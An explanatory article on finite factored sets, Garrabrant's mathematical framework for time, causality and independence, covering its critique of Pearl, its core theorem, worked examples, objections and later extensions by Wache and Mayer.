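# Finite factored sets: a theory of time and causality, and the dispute over its use for AI alignment

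## What problem were finite factored sets meant to solve?

Finite factored sets are a mathematical framework for reasoning about time, cause and independence. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published it in 2021. The framework treats a finite set of possible worlds as a product of independent factors, roughly as a map treats every place as a latitude combined with a longitude. That product determines which variables are independent of each other and which come before others. Garrabrant built the framework for agent foundations, research that seeks a mathematical understanding of agency, reasoning and goals as groundwork for AI alignment. Researchers disagree about whether it serves that purpose. The theorems hold regardless, but applying them to an actual AI system would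 require a theory of agents that nobody has yet completed. Garrabrant told Daniel Filan, in the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), that he had "opinions in both directions" about how useful such work is.

### Causes from correlations

The starting point was computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference. Pearl draws a situation as a causal graph. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect, and no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. For example, a graph of whether a car starts could have arrows from the battery and the fuel tank to the engine.

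d-Separation is a rule for working out from the arrows which variables must be independent. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), on the UCLA blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, explains it in terms of connecting paths. Two variables must be independent if every path between them is blocked, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on a path usually lets information through until someone learns its value, and then it blocks the path. The exception is a collider, a variable at which two arrows on the path meet head to head. A collider blocks the path until someone learns its value or the value of anything downstream of it.

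The car example shows why colliders behave oddly. Across all cars, battery charge is unrelated to fuel level. Among cars that will not start, the two are related, because a full tank means the failure must have another cause, which makes a flat battery more likely.

This oddity lets statistical data reveal the direction of causation. Suppose a variable Y correlates with both X and Z. If X and Z also correlate, but become independent once Y is known, three graphs fit: X → Y → Z, the same chain reversed, and Y as a common cause of both. No amount of such data can distinguish them. But if X and Z are independent, and become dependent once Y is known, only X → Y ← Z fits, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows. The data then give the direction of both arrows without an experiment.

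The inference needs two assumptions. The Markov condition is that every independence implied by d-separation in the graph holds in the data. Faithfulness is the converse, that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from two influences that happen to cancel exactly. The same pattern also arises if one hidden variable causes both X and Y and another causes both Y and Z.

In the talk transcribed in MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant called Pearl's approach "the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein", but he also said that Pearl was, in a way, cheating.

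### What the method takes for granted

The supposed cheat is that Pearl's method takes "a collection of variables" as given. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) points out that the method starts from data plus a decision about how to divide the world into variables, and that its results depend heavily on that decision. Philosophers of causation are familiar with this difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Markov condition can fail when variables are not "appropriately distinct". For example, if X, Y and Z are unrelated, X + Y and Y + Z will still correlate, though neither causes the other. The usual remedy is to choose better variables, and Garrabrant wanted a method that would help find them.

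His example borrows a word from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction. Imagine a pack of cards, each showing a 0 or a 1, in blue or in green. Call a card "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" otherwise. Suppose that the printer picked number and colour independently, with 60 per cent ones and 80 per cent blue. A pack of 100 then looks like this:

| Card | How many | Grue or bleen |
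|---|---|---|
| Green 0 | 8 | grue |
| Blue 0 | 32 | bleen |
| Green 1 | 12 | bleen |
| Blue 1 | 48 | grue |

An investigator who records number and colour finds them independent, with 80 per cent blue among the zeros and among the ones, and draws no arrow. A second investigator records number and grueness. Only 8 of the 40 zeros are grue, against 48 of the 60 ones, so this investigator finds a strong correlation and goes looking for its cause. Both have the same cards in front of them. (Had exactly half the cards been blue, the correlation would have vanished, and the second investigator would have had no hint that anything was amiss.)

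Grue's definition doesn't make it more artificial than blue, because the two concepts can be defined symmetrically. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen could define blue as "a grue 1 or a bleen 0". A statistical fact distinguishes the two vocabularies in this pack: number is independent of colour but not of grueness. But to use that fact, the second investigator would first have to think of colour as a candidate variable.

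One could instead start with the set of possible worlds, consider every variable that can be defined on it, and use the data to choose among them. Garrabrant takes up this idea, which raises his second complaint. Most of those variables are deterministic functions of others, as grueness is of number and colour, and Pearl's method of inference fails on them.

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, later gave a compact demonstration. Let X be a list of quantities, Y their mean, and Z equal to Y plus some independent noise. One can picture X as the energies of all the particles in a gas, Y as their average, and Z as the reading of an imperfect thermometer. Three things are then true:

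- Once one knows the mean Y, the full list X adds nothing about the reading Z.
- Once one knows the list X, the mean Y adds nothing about Z, because X already fixes Y.
- X and Y taken together do carry information about Z.

These cannot all be facts about d-separation in a causal graph. If Y separates X from Z, and X separates Y from Z, then nothing connects Z to X or Y. The obvious graph, X → Y → Z, gets the second fact wrong because the arrow from Y to Z stays open even when X is known. No other graph works either. According to the paper, even D-separation (with a capital D), an older extension of d-separation that handles deterministic nodes, does not cover this case.

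Garrabrant limits his criticism to the early chapters of Pearl's book *Causality* and to inference without experimental data. Pearl has other tools that allow for determinism, though Garrabrant thinks one can infer much less with them. The problem matters less to an epidemiologist, who can leave out redundant variables, than to someone who has to represent both a thing and a summary of that thing, such as pixels and the objects in a picture. The case that mattered to Garrabrant was an agent with an internal model of the world.

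### Agents inside the world they reason about

Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it is trying to change. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the problem with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, acts on it only through the controller, observes it only through the screen, and can hold all of it in his mind. Emmy is inside her world, smaller than it and made of the same stuff. No clean boundary separates her inputs from her outputs, and she can reason about and alter herself.

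Existing theory mostly describes Alexei. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not itself computable, so it is not among the environments it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among the first one's hypotheses, and proofs that assume otherwise no longer apply. The problem is still open. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines perhaps the most direct fix, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations, and reports both positive and negative results.

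For Emmy, her own choice is another fact about her environment. This causes problems even in trivial decisions, such as whether to take a five-dollar bill or a ten. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten, the probability that she takes the five is zero, so she has to divide by zero to calculate the expected value of taking it.

The same entanglement seems to make causation circular. Filan gave Garrabrant an example from the board game Go. A player forecasts what will happen after a move, the forecast influences the choice of move, and the move influences what happens. If the forecast is a summary of what happens, the causal graph also needs an arrow from the outcome to the forecast. The arrows then form a loop, which a causal graph may not contain.

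Newcomb's problem, an old puzzle in decision theory, is a similar case. A predictor who can foresee a player's choice puts a large sum in a closed box only if the player will leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The predictor fills the box before the player chooses, yet it is natural to say that the choice explains why the box was filled.

In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), the preamble to the framework, Garrabrant defined agency as time travel, a mechanism by which the future affects the past. He suspected that the loops come from confusing a thing with a coarse copy of it. On this view, the forecast is an abstract version of the outcome and could come before it, which would break the loop. This is hard to express in a causal graph, because any arrow that follows the deterministic function runs from the detailed version to the coarse one, and so in the wrong direction, from outcome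 to forecast.

Filan objected that forecasts can be wrong, so a forecast is not really a function of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but answered that some things are still determined in high-level models, such as two calculators running the same sum. He was not sure, though, that determinism was his main disagreement with Pearl. He thought the deeper difference was that he doesn't consider variables to be anything more than the information they carry. In his view, if two variables are exact copies, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable responds to, but a causal graph has to draw the arrow from one or the other. A reader who thinks that variables stand for distinct mechanisms in the world will find this much less persuasive than the thermometer example.

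Two earlier projects led Garrabrant to finite factored sets. Logical induction, from 2016, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It took time for granted, and he came to feel that he was building on something he did not understand. Cartesian frames, from 2020, describe a world as a function of two inputs, the agent's choice and the environment's choice. Writing these inputs as a product assumes that one could change the agent's choice without changing the environment's. This troubled him, and he wanted to derive that independence from something more basic. Late in 2020 he began to work on what a product is. He announced the result on 18 May 2021, a talk and a first blog post followed within about a week, and the paper with the proofs came out that September.

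### Partitions and factorizations

A partition divides a set into non-overlapping parts that together cover it. It can represent a variable whose values are the parts, or a question whose answers are the parts. For example, "is the card blue?" splits the pack in two. A factorization of a set is a set of partitions, called factors, each with more than one part, such that if you choose any one part from each factor, the chosen parts have exactly one element in common. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one factorization of it.

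The smallest set with more than one factorization has four elements. These are the factorizations of {0, 1, 2, 3}:

| Factors | As questions |
|---|---|
| {0}/{1}/{2}/{3} | Which number is it? |
| {0,1}/{2,3} with {0,2}/{1,3} | Small or large? Even or odd? |
| {0,1}/{2,3} with {0,3}/{1,2} | Small or large? Outer or inner? |
| {0,2}/{1,3} with {0,3}/{1,2} | Even or odd? Outer or inner? |

We can check the second row by combining the answers. Small and even leaves 0, small and odd leaves 1, large and even leaves 2, and large and odd leaves 3. Each pair of answers leaves one number, and every number appears once.

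The set has no other factorizations. The numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to the size of the set, so a four-element set allows either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each. All parts of a factor must also be the same size, and only three partitions split the set into two pairs. Any two of these partitions form a factorization, but all three together do not, because some combinations of answers, such as small, even and inner, match no number in the set.

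A set with a prime number of elements has only the one-factor factorization, but for other sizes the count grows quickly. A six-element set has 61 factorizations, of which one has a single factor and 60 combine a two-way split with a three-way split. An eight-element set has 1,681. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work with over 300,000 entries, did not list these counts. It added them as sequence A338681 on 30 April 2021. The entry, *The number of factorizations of an n-element set*, describes the sequence as a multiplicative analogue of the Bell numbers, which count partitions. Garrabrant took the gap as an objective sign that he had found something neglected. It is decent evidence that few people had counted factorizations, though products of sets are among the most common objects in mathematics.

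The four elements can represent the four kinds of card, with 0 as the green 0, 1 as the blue 0, 2 as the green 1 and 3 as the blue 1. Small or large is then the number on the card, even or odd is its colour, and outer or inner is grue or bleen. Each two-factor factorization treats two of these properties as basic and derives the third from them. Combinatorics alone doesn't favour any of the three factorizations. But Garrabrant requires the factors to be statistically independent, and in the pack of 100 only number and colour are, so the data favour the factorization that uses those two.

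## How does a factorization define independence and time?

Given a factorization, Garrabrant defines both independence and time using the history of a variable, which is the smallest set of factors that determines its value.

### Histories

The set of eight three-bit strings, from 000 to 111, can be factored into its three bits. Any question about a string is a variable. The variable's history is the set of bits someone would have to see to be sure of answering the question.

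| Question | History |
|---|---|
| Is the first bit 1? | first bit |
| Read as a binary number, is the string at least 2? | first and second bits |
| Do the second and third bits match? | second and third bits |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | all three bits |
| Does the string have three bits? | none |

A factorization guarantees that a smallest set always exists. For example, if bits one and two are enough to answer some question, and bits two and three are also enough, then both pairs can be reduced to the second bit. To see why, suppose two strings with the same second bit, such as 000 and 101, are mixed into 001. The mixture agrees with 000 on bits one and two, so it gives the same answer as 000. It agrees with 101 on bits two and three, so it gives the same answer as 101. The two original strings therefore give the same answer. The argument works because every mixture of two strings is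 also in the set being factored.

Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. X is before Y if Y's history contains X's, and strictly before if Y's history is also larger. For example, the first bit is orthogonal to whether the second and third bits match, and it is strictly before whether the number is at least 2. The histories of those last two variables share the second bit, so the variables are not orthogonal, but neither is before the other. Two variables with the same history, such as whether the first two bits match and whether the number is at least 2, are each before the other, but neither is strictly before.

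In the talk that MIRI transcribed, Garrabrant used the Game of Life to illustrate why this can be called time. The game is a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules depending on their neighbours. The starting grid determines everything that follows, so the starting cells can serve as factors. The history of a cell's state contains nine starting cells after one step and twenty-five after two. These histories resemble the past light cones of physics, the regions from which a signal could have reached an event.

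Garrabrant also proves that X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is orthogonal to X. In other words, whatever is useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. Because any factors that determine the details also determine a summary of them, a summary is always before the thing it summarises, though not always strictly. Garrabrant wanted this ordering for an agent's forecasts.

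### What conditioning does

If we learn that all three bits are equal, only 000 and 111 remain, and the first bit's history grows from the first bit alone to all three bits.

This follows from the full definition. Given some evidence, a set of factors must pass two tests to count as a history, and the history is the smallest set that passes both:

- **Determination.** Among the strings that remain, the chosen factors determine the variable.
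- **Mixing.** If we take the chosen factors from one remaining string and all the other factors from another, the result is also a remaining string.

The first bit determines itself, but it fails the mixing test because combining the first bit of 000 with the rest of 111 gives 011, which contradicts the evidence. Any two bits fail in the same way, so only the full set passes. Without the mixing test, there would be no smallest set, because any one of the three bits would determine the first.

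Weaker evidence makes fewer factors dependent on each other. If we learn only that the first two bits match, the third still varies freely, and the first bit's history is just the first two bits. Similarly, the battery and fuel became dependent only once we learned that the car would not start.

Evidence can also shrink a history. The questions of whether the first bit matches the second and whether it matches the third both depend on the first bit, so they are not orthogonal. Once we know the first bit, one question depends only on the second bit and the other only on the third, so they become orthogonal, like two effects of a common cause once the cause is known. Two variables are orthogonal given a third if they are orthogonal given each of its values.

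A variable whose value the evidence determines has an empty history, so it is orthogonal to everything. This lets the theory represent the gas and thermometer example, which no causal graph could, provided the energies take finitely many values. Given the full list of energies, the mean has an empty history, so it is orthogonal to the thermometer reading. Given only the mean, the list depends on the particles and the reading depends only on the thermometer's noise, so these two are also orthogonal. Given nothing, the list and the reading both depend on the particles, so they are not orthogonal.

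### The fundamental theorem

So far there have been no probabilities. To add them, we give each factor its own probabilities and multiply, so that P(011) is the probability that the first bit is 0, times the probability that the second is 1, times the probability that the third is 1. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets concerns all distributions of this kind. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every such distribution, X and Y are independent given Z. As an equation, for all values x, y and z:

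P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z)

The theorem corresponds to the one linking d-separation to independence in causal graphs. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the Alignment Newsletter, understood each step of the proof but did not have a great intuition for the whole. But the main device is simple enough to show with three bits.

Write a₀ and a₁ for the two values of the first bit, b₀ and b₁ for the second, and c₀ and c₁ for the third. The string 011 becomes the product a₀b₁c₁. The characteristic polynomial of an event is the sum of the products for its strings:

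- First two bits equal: a₀b₀c₀ + a₀b₀c₁ + a₁b₁c₀ + a₁b₁c₁ = (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁)(c₀ + c₁)
- All three bits equal: a₀b₀c₀ + a₁b₁c₁, which has no simpler factors

The way a polynomial factors shows which bits the evidence makes dependent on one another. Replacing the letters with probabilities gives the probability of the event.

One direction of the proof assumes orthogonality, meaning that X and Y have separate histories given z. The polynomial for z then splits into one piece for X's factors and another for the rest. Adding the information x changes only the first piece, and adding y changes only the second. The equation above therefore holds between the polynomials, and so for any probabilities.

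The other direction starts from independence in every distribution. The polynomials on the two sides then agree for all positive values of the letters, because any positive values become probabilities after rescaling. Polynomials that agree over such a large region are identical, so the polynomial for z divides the product of the polynomials for "x and z" and "y and z". If the histories of X and Y given z shared a factor, the letters for that factor would appear in one irreducible piece of z's polynomial. Like a prime number, an irreducible polynomial that divides a product must divide one of its terms. This piece would therefore divide the polynomial for "x and z" for every x, or the one for "y and z" for every y. But if it divides the polynomial for every x, learning X gives no information about the factors in that piece, so they cannot be in X's history. The same holds for Y, so the two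 histories cannot share a factor.

The theorem requires independence in every distribution because a single distribution can contain extra independences by coincidence. Each coincidence requires some non-zero polynomial in the factors' probabilities to equal zero, which almost surely doesn't happen when the probabilities are picked at random. An investigator sees only one distribution and has to assume that it is in general position, meaning that it contains no such coincidences.

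### Inferring order from two bits

Suppose someone sends a bit X down a noisy wire. V is 1 if the wire flips the bit, and Y is the bit that arrives. Y is the exclusive-or of X and V, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Let X and V be independent, with P(X=1) = 0.6 and P(V=1) = 0.3.

| X | V | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
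| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |

Adding the two middle rows gives P(Y=1) = 0.54. Now imagine an investigator who has a long record of X and Y and has never heard of the wire. With only these two variables, Pearl's method finds a correlation and no direction. But the investigator can also compute V, as the exclusive-or of X and Y, and test all three pairs:

| Pair | Probability that both are 1 | Probability if independent |
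|---|---|---|
| X and V | 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| X and Y | 0.42 | 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.324 |
| V and Y | 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.162 |

Only X and V are independent. Assuming general position, they are also orthogonal. The investigator does not have to guess the true factors. Garrabrant allows any finite factored set that could lie behind the data, including ones with hidden factors, and accepts only conclusions that hold in all of them. Here X is strictly before Y in every case:

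1. Y and V together determine X, so X's history lies in the union of Y's history and V's history.
2. X and V are orthogonal, so no factor in X's history is in V's. X's history therefore lies entirely in Y's.
3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same argument V's history lies entirely in Y's.
4. V varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's, so Y's history is larger.

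(The published proof has an intersection sign in step 1 where it needs a union, evidently a misprint.)

V is strictly before Y for the same reason. In the pack of cards, number and colour come before grueness. Garrabrant infers from this that number and colour are more primitive concepts than grue, as well as earlier in time.

The paper's other example adds a third bit, Z, which we can picture as a copy of Y with occasional mistakes. Given only X, Y and Z, Pearl's method finds a chain but can't determine which end comes first. Garrabrant also uses V and proves that X is strictly before Y and Y strictly before Z. Once Y is known, X and V give no further information about Z, so the factors behind Y can affect Z only by changing Y. Z correlates with X, so those factors do affect it. Every factor in Y's history is therefore in Z's, and Z also has some randomness of its own.

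### The trouble with one half

Readers of the 2021 talk raised several objections in the online discussion. One pointed out that if X and Y each have probability one half, X is independent of their exclusive-or no matter how X and Y are related. Let X be whether a person is above median height, and Y whether the person is above median age. Suppose that 30 per cent of people are above both medians. The rest of the table follows:

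| | Older half | Younger half |
|---|---|---|
| Taller half | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Shorter half | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The exclusive-or, V, is 1 for people who are tall and young or short and old, which has probability 0.4. The probability that someone is tall and V is 1 is 0.2, which equals 0.5 × 0.4. So X and V are independent, and by the proof above, height would come strictly before age. But Y and V are also independent, which would put age strictly before height. Testing every pair reveals this contradiction, but an investigator who stops after the first test will believe something false.

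The defence is that this distribution is not in general position. Rohin Shah likewise treats the fair-coin case as special and in some sense accidental, and Pearl's method needs a similar assumption, faithfulness. The commenter accepted that the method fails only in special cases, but asked which real situations are not special. Garrabrant replied by returning to the complaint that Pearl's method depends on the choice of variables. That is a good reason to want an alternative, but it doesn't establish when the factored-set method can be trusted. Probabilities of exactly one half are also less unusual than the theory suggests, because people create them whenever they toss a fair coin or split a sample at the median.

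A related problem arises when all four combinations of X and Y are equally likely, because X, Y and V are then independent in every pair. The factorization cannot account for all three independences. If it did, X's history would share nothing with Y's or V's but would also have to lie in their union, so it would be empty and X could not vary. We can choose any two of the three variables as factors, but then two of the three independences are coincidences. Garrabrant concedes that the framework has no reasonable way to think about this distribution. He calls this a major obstacle to inferring a causal order among mathematical statements from the probabilities that logical induction assigns them, because near-uniform distributions would probably be common there.

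### What does "before" mean?

Another objection concerned the word "before". In the commenter's example, Alice knows the numbers in three sealed envelopes, and Bob knows those three and seven more. They may have looked separately, Alice may have looked first and told Bob, or Bob may have looked first and told Alice. In all three cases, Alice's knowledge counts as strictly before Bob's. The commenter concluded that "before" seems to mean only that something depends on fewer basic facts.

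Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had called history the most natural way to recover causal structure in these models. He agreed that "causal" was not quite the right word, but thought the definition might still capture what matters about causality. If Alice could misread a number, her possible error would be another factor, and her knowledge would no longer be before Bob's. If she could not misread it in any possible world, nobody could change what she knows without changing what is in the envelopes. Garrabrant endorsed this view, at least provisionally, and thought it pointed to the largest disagreement with Pearl.

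The commenter then gave Alice an extra envelope that Bob never sees, so her knowledge is no longer before Bob's. If she later forgets the extra number, her knowledge is before Bob's again, as though forgetting had sent her back in time. Garrabrant accepted that this order differs from physical time, and said this was part of the reason for using the word "time" rather than "causality". Alice's knowledge after forgetting is a different variable, with its own place in the order.

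A two-cell machine that Garrabrant described in the same discussion shows how his order differs from clock time. At each step the first cell stays the same, and the second becomes the exclusive-or of the two. If the cells start as X and V from the wire example, they hold X and Y after one step, and the inference correctly puts the second cell's new state after its old one. Another step turns Y back into V. This state is the latest by the clock, but in Garrabrant's order it is no later than the starting state, because it carries the same information.

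The commenter also asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y. Garrabrant admitted having no great answer and said this was not a good sign, but offered some partial ones. For instance, if X and Y are nodes in some causal graph that fits the data without deterministic links or coincidences, a path of arrows leads from X to Y. That is useful, but it explains "before" in terms of causal graphs, the theory that the framework was supposed to improve on. The envelope objection seems right about the word "before", which describes an order of dependence. This order matches time when later things depend on everything that earlier things depend on, and perhaps on more.

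### Are the factors independent, and are variables only information?

A third objection was that we need not assume the world is determined by independent factors. Even if we can control several things separately, they may not vary independently when left alone. Garrabrant replied that the assumption seemed at least as well motivated as the corresponding one for causal graphs.

Rohin Shah's example of rain and a wet pavement makes the assumption easier to accept. Rain and wetness are not independent, but they do not have to be the factors. The factors can be whether it rains, whether the pavement would get wet if it rained, and whether it would get wet if it didn't. Rain depends on only the first factor and wetness depends on all three, so rain is strictly before wetness. Christiano made the same point more generally, arguing that causal models already give each variable its own independent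 source of noise, and that finite factored sets keep these sources but drop the causal graph.

Independence of the factors rules out very little, because any distribution fits a factored set with a single factor that has one part for each outcome. Inference relies mainly on the assumption of general position, under which an independence in the data implies a fact about the structure.

The same commenter argued that variables are more than the information they carry. Suppose that in one causal model X is always 1 and Y copies X, while in another X and Y are both always 1 but have no connection. Setting X to 0 would change Y in the first model but not in the second. Finite factored sets do not represent this difference. Garrabrant agreed that Pearl's models contain this extra structure, but denied that it corresponds to anything real.

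Christiano's reply about the envelopes also applies to an objection an engineer might raise here, that forcing a thermometer's needle upwards does not heat the room. If someone can force the needle, it is not an exact copy of the temperature, and the set of possible worlds should include a factor for the interference. The needle's history then contains a factor that the temperature's does not, which distinguishes the two variables. If no possible world contains any interference, Garrabrant sees nothing left to disagree about, while a follower of Pearl still holds that one variable responds to the other.

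## How far has later work carried the programme?

In 2021, Garrabrant listed open problems in inferring order from data, infinite sets and embedded agency. Since then, the mathematics has advanced much further than the applications. Later work has shown that causal graphs are a special case of the theory and has extended it to infinite sets. But nobody seems to have published a general method for inferring order, and the ideas about agents are still mostly definitions.

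### Causal graphs as a special case

The first follow-up work explained the framework, and new theorems came later. Thomas Kehrenberg worked through some toy examples in March 2022, and Magdalena Wache published an illustrated guide, "Finite Factored Sets in Pictures", that December. MIRI's online sequence on the framework includes both. Wache presented the framework as a theory of causality more than of time, and later wrote two posts connecting it to causal graphs.

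In December 2024 Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues restated the framework as factored space models. A factored space model consists of independent background variables, called factors, and observed variables that are functions of them. Orthogonality becomes "structural independence", and the rest of the vocabulary comes from ordinary probability theory.

Any causal graph can be turned into such a model. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values that its direct causes can take. In the graph "rain → wet pavement", rain has no causes and gets one factor, while the pavement gets two. These are the three factors of Rohin Shah's example, here with made-up probabilities:

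| Factor | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Does it rain? | 0.3 |
| Would the pavement be wet if it rained? | 0.9 |
| Would the pavement be wet if it did not rain? | 0.2 |

To find out whether the pavement is wet, we look at the first factor, then read the answer from whichever of the other two applies. The pavement is therefore wet with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Adjusting the three numbers gives every distribution that the graph allows. Assuming that the two pavement factors are independent makes no difference to the data, because each day reveals only one of them. The main drawback is size, since a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 factors.

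Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, under this translation, two variables are d-separated given some others exactly when they are structurally independent given those others. They also prove that a chain of arrows leads from one variable to another exactly when the first variable's history is contained in the second's. Mayer (2025), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, points out that these two facts are enough to recover the whole graph. The independences determine which variables are directly linked, and the histories determine the direction of each arrow.

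The translation does not always work in reverse, since no causal graph can represent the gas and its thermometer. Garrabrant had suggested using the pattern in that example to test whether an abstraction is good. A summary is good if, once you know it, the details give no further information about anything you care about. The mean energy passes this test if you only care about the thermometer, but not if you care whether some particle is fast enough to escape.

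Mayer adds that D-separation, the older extension for deterministic variables, takes account of the fact that one variable is a function of others, but not of which function it is. For example, we could add two sensors to the noisy wire that each detect, with occasional errors, whether the wire flipped the bit. Anyone who knows the bit sent and the bit received can work out whether it flipped, so one sensor's reading then gives no information about the other's. Structural independence includes this fact, but D-separation does not, because with a different function the two bits might not reveal the flip.

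### Inferring order

The proofs about the wire and the noisy copy each cover a single case, worked out by hand. The general problem is to determine whether X must be before Y, given a set of observable outcomes and a list of which variables are orthogonal given which others. Garrabrant did not know whether this is decidable, meaning whether a computer could always answer it. A computer can try larger and larger factored sets, and if one fits the list without X being before Y, the answer is no. But the search can never establish a yes unless someone proves a limit on how large the factored sets need to be.

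A decidable problem can still take too long to solve in practice. A set of only ten outcomes has 115,975 partitions, which gives over a thousand trillion statements of the form "X is independent of Y given Z".

A reader asked online whether the framework could be used to learn objects from a video, or to identify concepts inside a language model. Mayer replied that he was writing up the decidability of inference and would probably work on efficient inference next. He expected to publish in about a month, under the name "Logical Time Theory". None of the five posts on his page in August 2026 is about decidability. No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle either question.

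Mayer has, however, extended the wire example from bits to ordinary numbers. If V₁ is independent of the sum V₁ + V₂, and the distribution is in general position, then V₁ is before V₂. The argument is the same as for the exclusive-or. In a heated building, for example, the indoor temperature can be treated as the outdoor temperature plus the warmth that the heating adds. If the thermostat compensates fully for the weather, the indoor temperature varies only through the thermostat's own errors, so it is independent of the outdoor temperature. By the theorem, the outdoor temperature is then before the heating, which is correct. But by the same reasoning the indoor temperature is also before the heating, because the indoor temperature carries only the information in those errors. This is a reasonable order of dependence, but an engineer would not call it cause and effect.

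Worse, it is easy to find independences in continuous data that point both ways. Suppose that the heights of fathers and sons, measured from the average, have the same spread, a correlation of one half and a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve). The son's height minus half the father's is independent of the father's height, which puts fathers before sons. But the father's height minus half the son's is independent of the son's height, which puts sons before fathers. These independences cannot both be structural. Any two correlated quantities with a joint normal distribution produce the same conflict, so the problem extends beyond fair coins and samples split at the median. An investigator who may define any variable needs another way to tell which independences are coincidences.

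Garrabrant also thought that data might reveal order even without any independences. Suppose a machine converts each set of three coin tosses into one of five symbols. Three coins with unknown biases have three free probabilities, while a distribution over five symbols has four, so the coins can produce only a small part of the possible distributions. Data that matched one of those distributions would be evidence about the coins. Nobody seems to have turned this idea into a method.

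The most ambitious aim is to learn the causal variables from raw data, which machine-learning researchers call causal representation learning. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an image, where the data are pixels and the causal variables are the positions of objects. The positions are functions of the pixels, and factored space models allow variables to be related in this way. Researchers can therefore use the models to state what conditions a learned variable should satisfy, but the models don't include a procedure for finding one. Even 100 black-or-white pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so no procedure could check every partition. There do not appear to be any experiments on real images, videos or networks.

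### Infinite sets

Garrabrant assumed finite sets mostly for convenience, and hoped to remove the assumption to describe physics. Arrows in a causal graph run from direct causes to effects, which suits events that happen in steps. The relation "before" does not require a next step, so it might also describe continuous time.

With infinitely many factors, though, a variable may have no smallest set of factors that determines it. One example is whether an infinite sequence of bits contains only finitely many 1s. You can work out the answer without the first bit, or without the first million. No single bit is needed, so no bit belongs to every set that determines the answer. But the empty set does not determine it, because the answer is not the same for every sequence.

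The fundamental theorem also fails. Whether all the bits are 0 and whether all the bits are 1 are questions that each depend on every bit, so they should not count as orthogonal. But in every distribution where the bits are independent, at least one of these two events has probability zero. An event of probability zero is independent of everything, so the two questions are independent in all these distributions. Garrabrant therefore conjectured only that the theorem holds for finite-dimensional sets, which have finitely many factors but may have infinitely many values for each.

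Mayer proved a version of the theorem for any number of factors, including infinitely many. He fixes a reference distribution and considers only distributions that keep the factors independent and agree with the reference about which events have probability zero, so those events can be ignored. If the reference is an endless run of fair coin tosses, "finitely many 1s" has probability zero, so the question of whether there are finitely many 1s has an empty history and the puzzle disappears. Mayer also replaces the mixing test with the condition that the chosen factors are independent of all the others given Z. With these changes, X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution he considers if and only if their histories given Z are disjoint, ignoring cases of probability zero.

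Mayer uses a second description of history, because the polynomials of the original proof do not work here. This description may be the most intuitive one so far. X's history given Z consists of exactly those factors whose probabilities can affect the probability of X given Z. This explains why a history can grow when we learn something. Suppose that two bits are independent and the first is a fair coin. Once we learn that they match, the probability that the first is 1 becomes 0.5 if the second is also fair, but 0.9 if the second had a 0.9 probability of being 1. The second bit's probabilities affect the result, so the second bit belongs to the first bit's history given the match.

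The main step of the proof is short in the simplest case, with nothing conditioned on. Suppose that events A and B are independent in every distribution that keeps the factors independent. Change the probabilities of one factor, so that A's probability goes from p to p′ and B's goes from q to q′. The average of the old and new distributions also keeps the factors independent, so A and B must be independent in it too:

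(p + p′)/2 × (q + q′)/2 = (pq + p′q′)/2

This rearranges to (p − p′)(q − q′) = 0. So the change can affect A or B, but not both. Mayer then shows that if a factor can affect A, no change to it can affect B, so the histories are disjoint.

He also proves that arbitrarily small changes to the factors' probabilities can destroy any independence that is not structural. This result gives the assumption of general position a firmer basis in the infinite case. Non-structural independences can still occur in practice, as they do with the fathers and sons.

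Whether the 2021 conjecture is settled depends on whether it must cover conditioning on values of probability zero, such as one exact temperature. If the theorem only has to hold for values with positive probability, the conjecture appears to follow from the finite case. When two histories share a factor, a finite grid of elements is enough to show this, and a distribution can put all its probability on that grid. But continuous quantities require conditioning on values of probability zero, and for that case Mayer has a counterexample to the original definition with only two factors. Each relevant value of Z leaves four elements, which combine two values of one factor with two values of the other, so they pass the mixing test. Independence would require the products of diagonally opposite weights to be equal, but the relative weights can be 1, 1, 1 and 15/16. The 2021 definition would therefore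 make the two factors orthogonal given Z although they are dependent.

Mayer's definition avoids this error, but it depends on the reference distribution. He shows that no history of the same kind can work for all distributions at once. He conjectures that a history could do so if it assigned factors to events instead of to individual outcomes, but this remains open.

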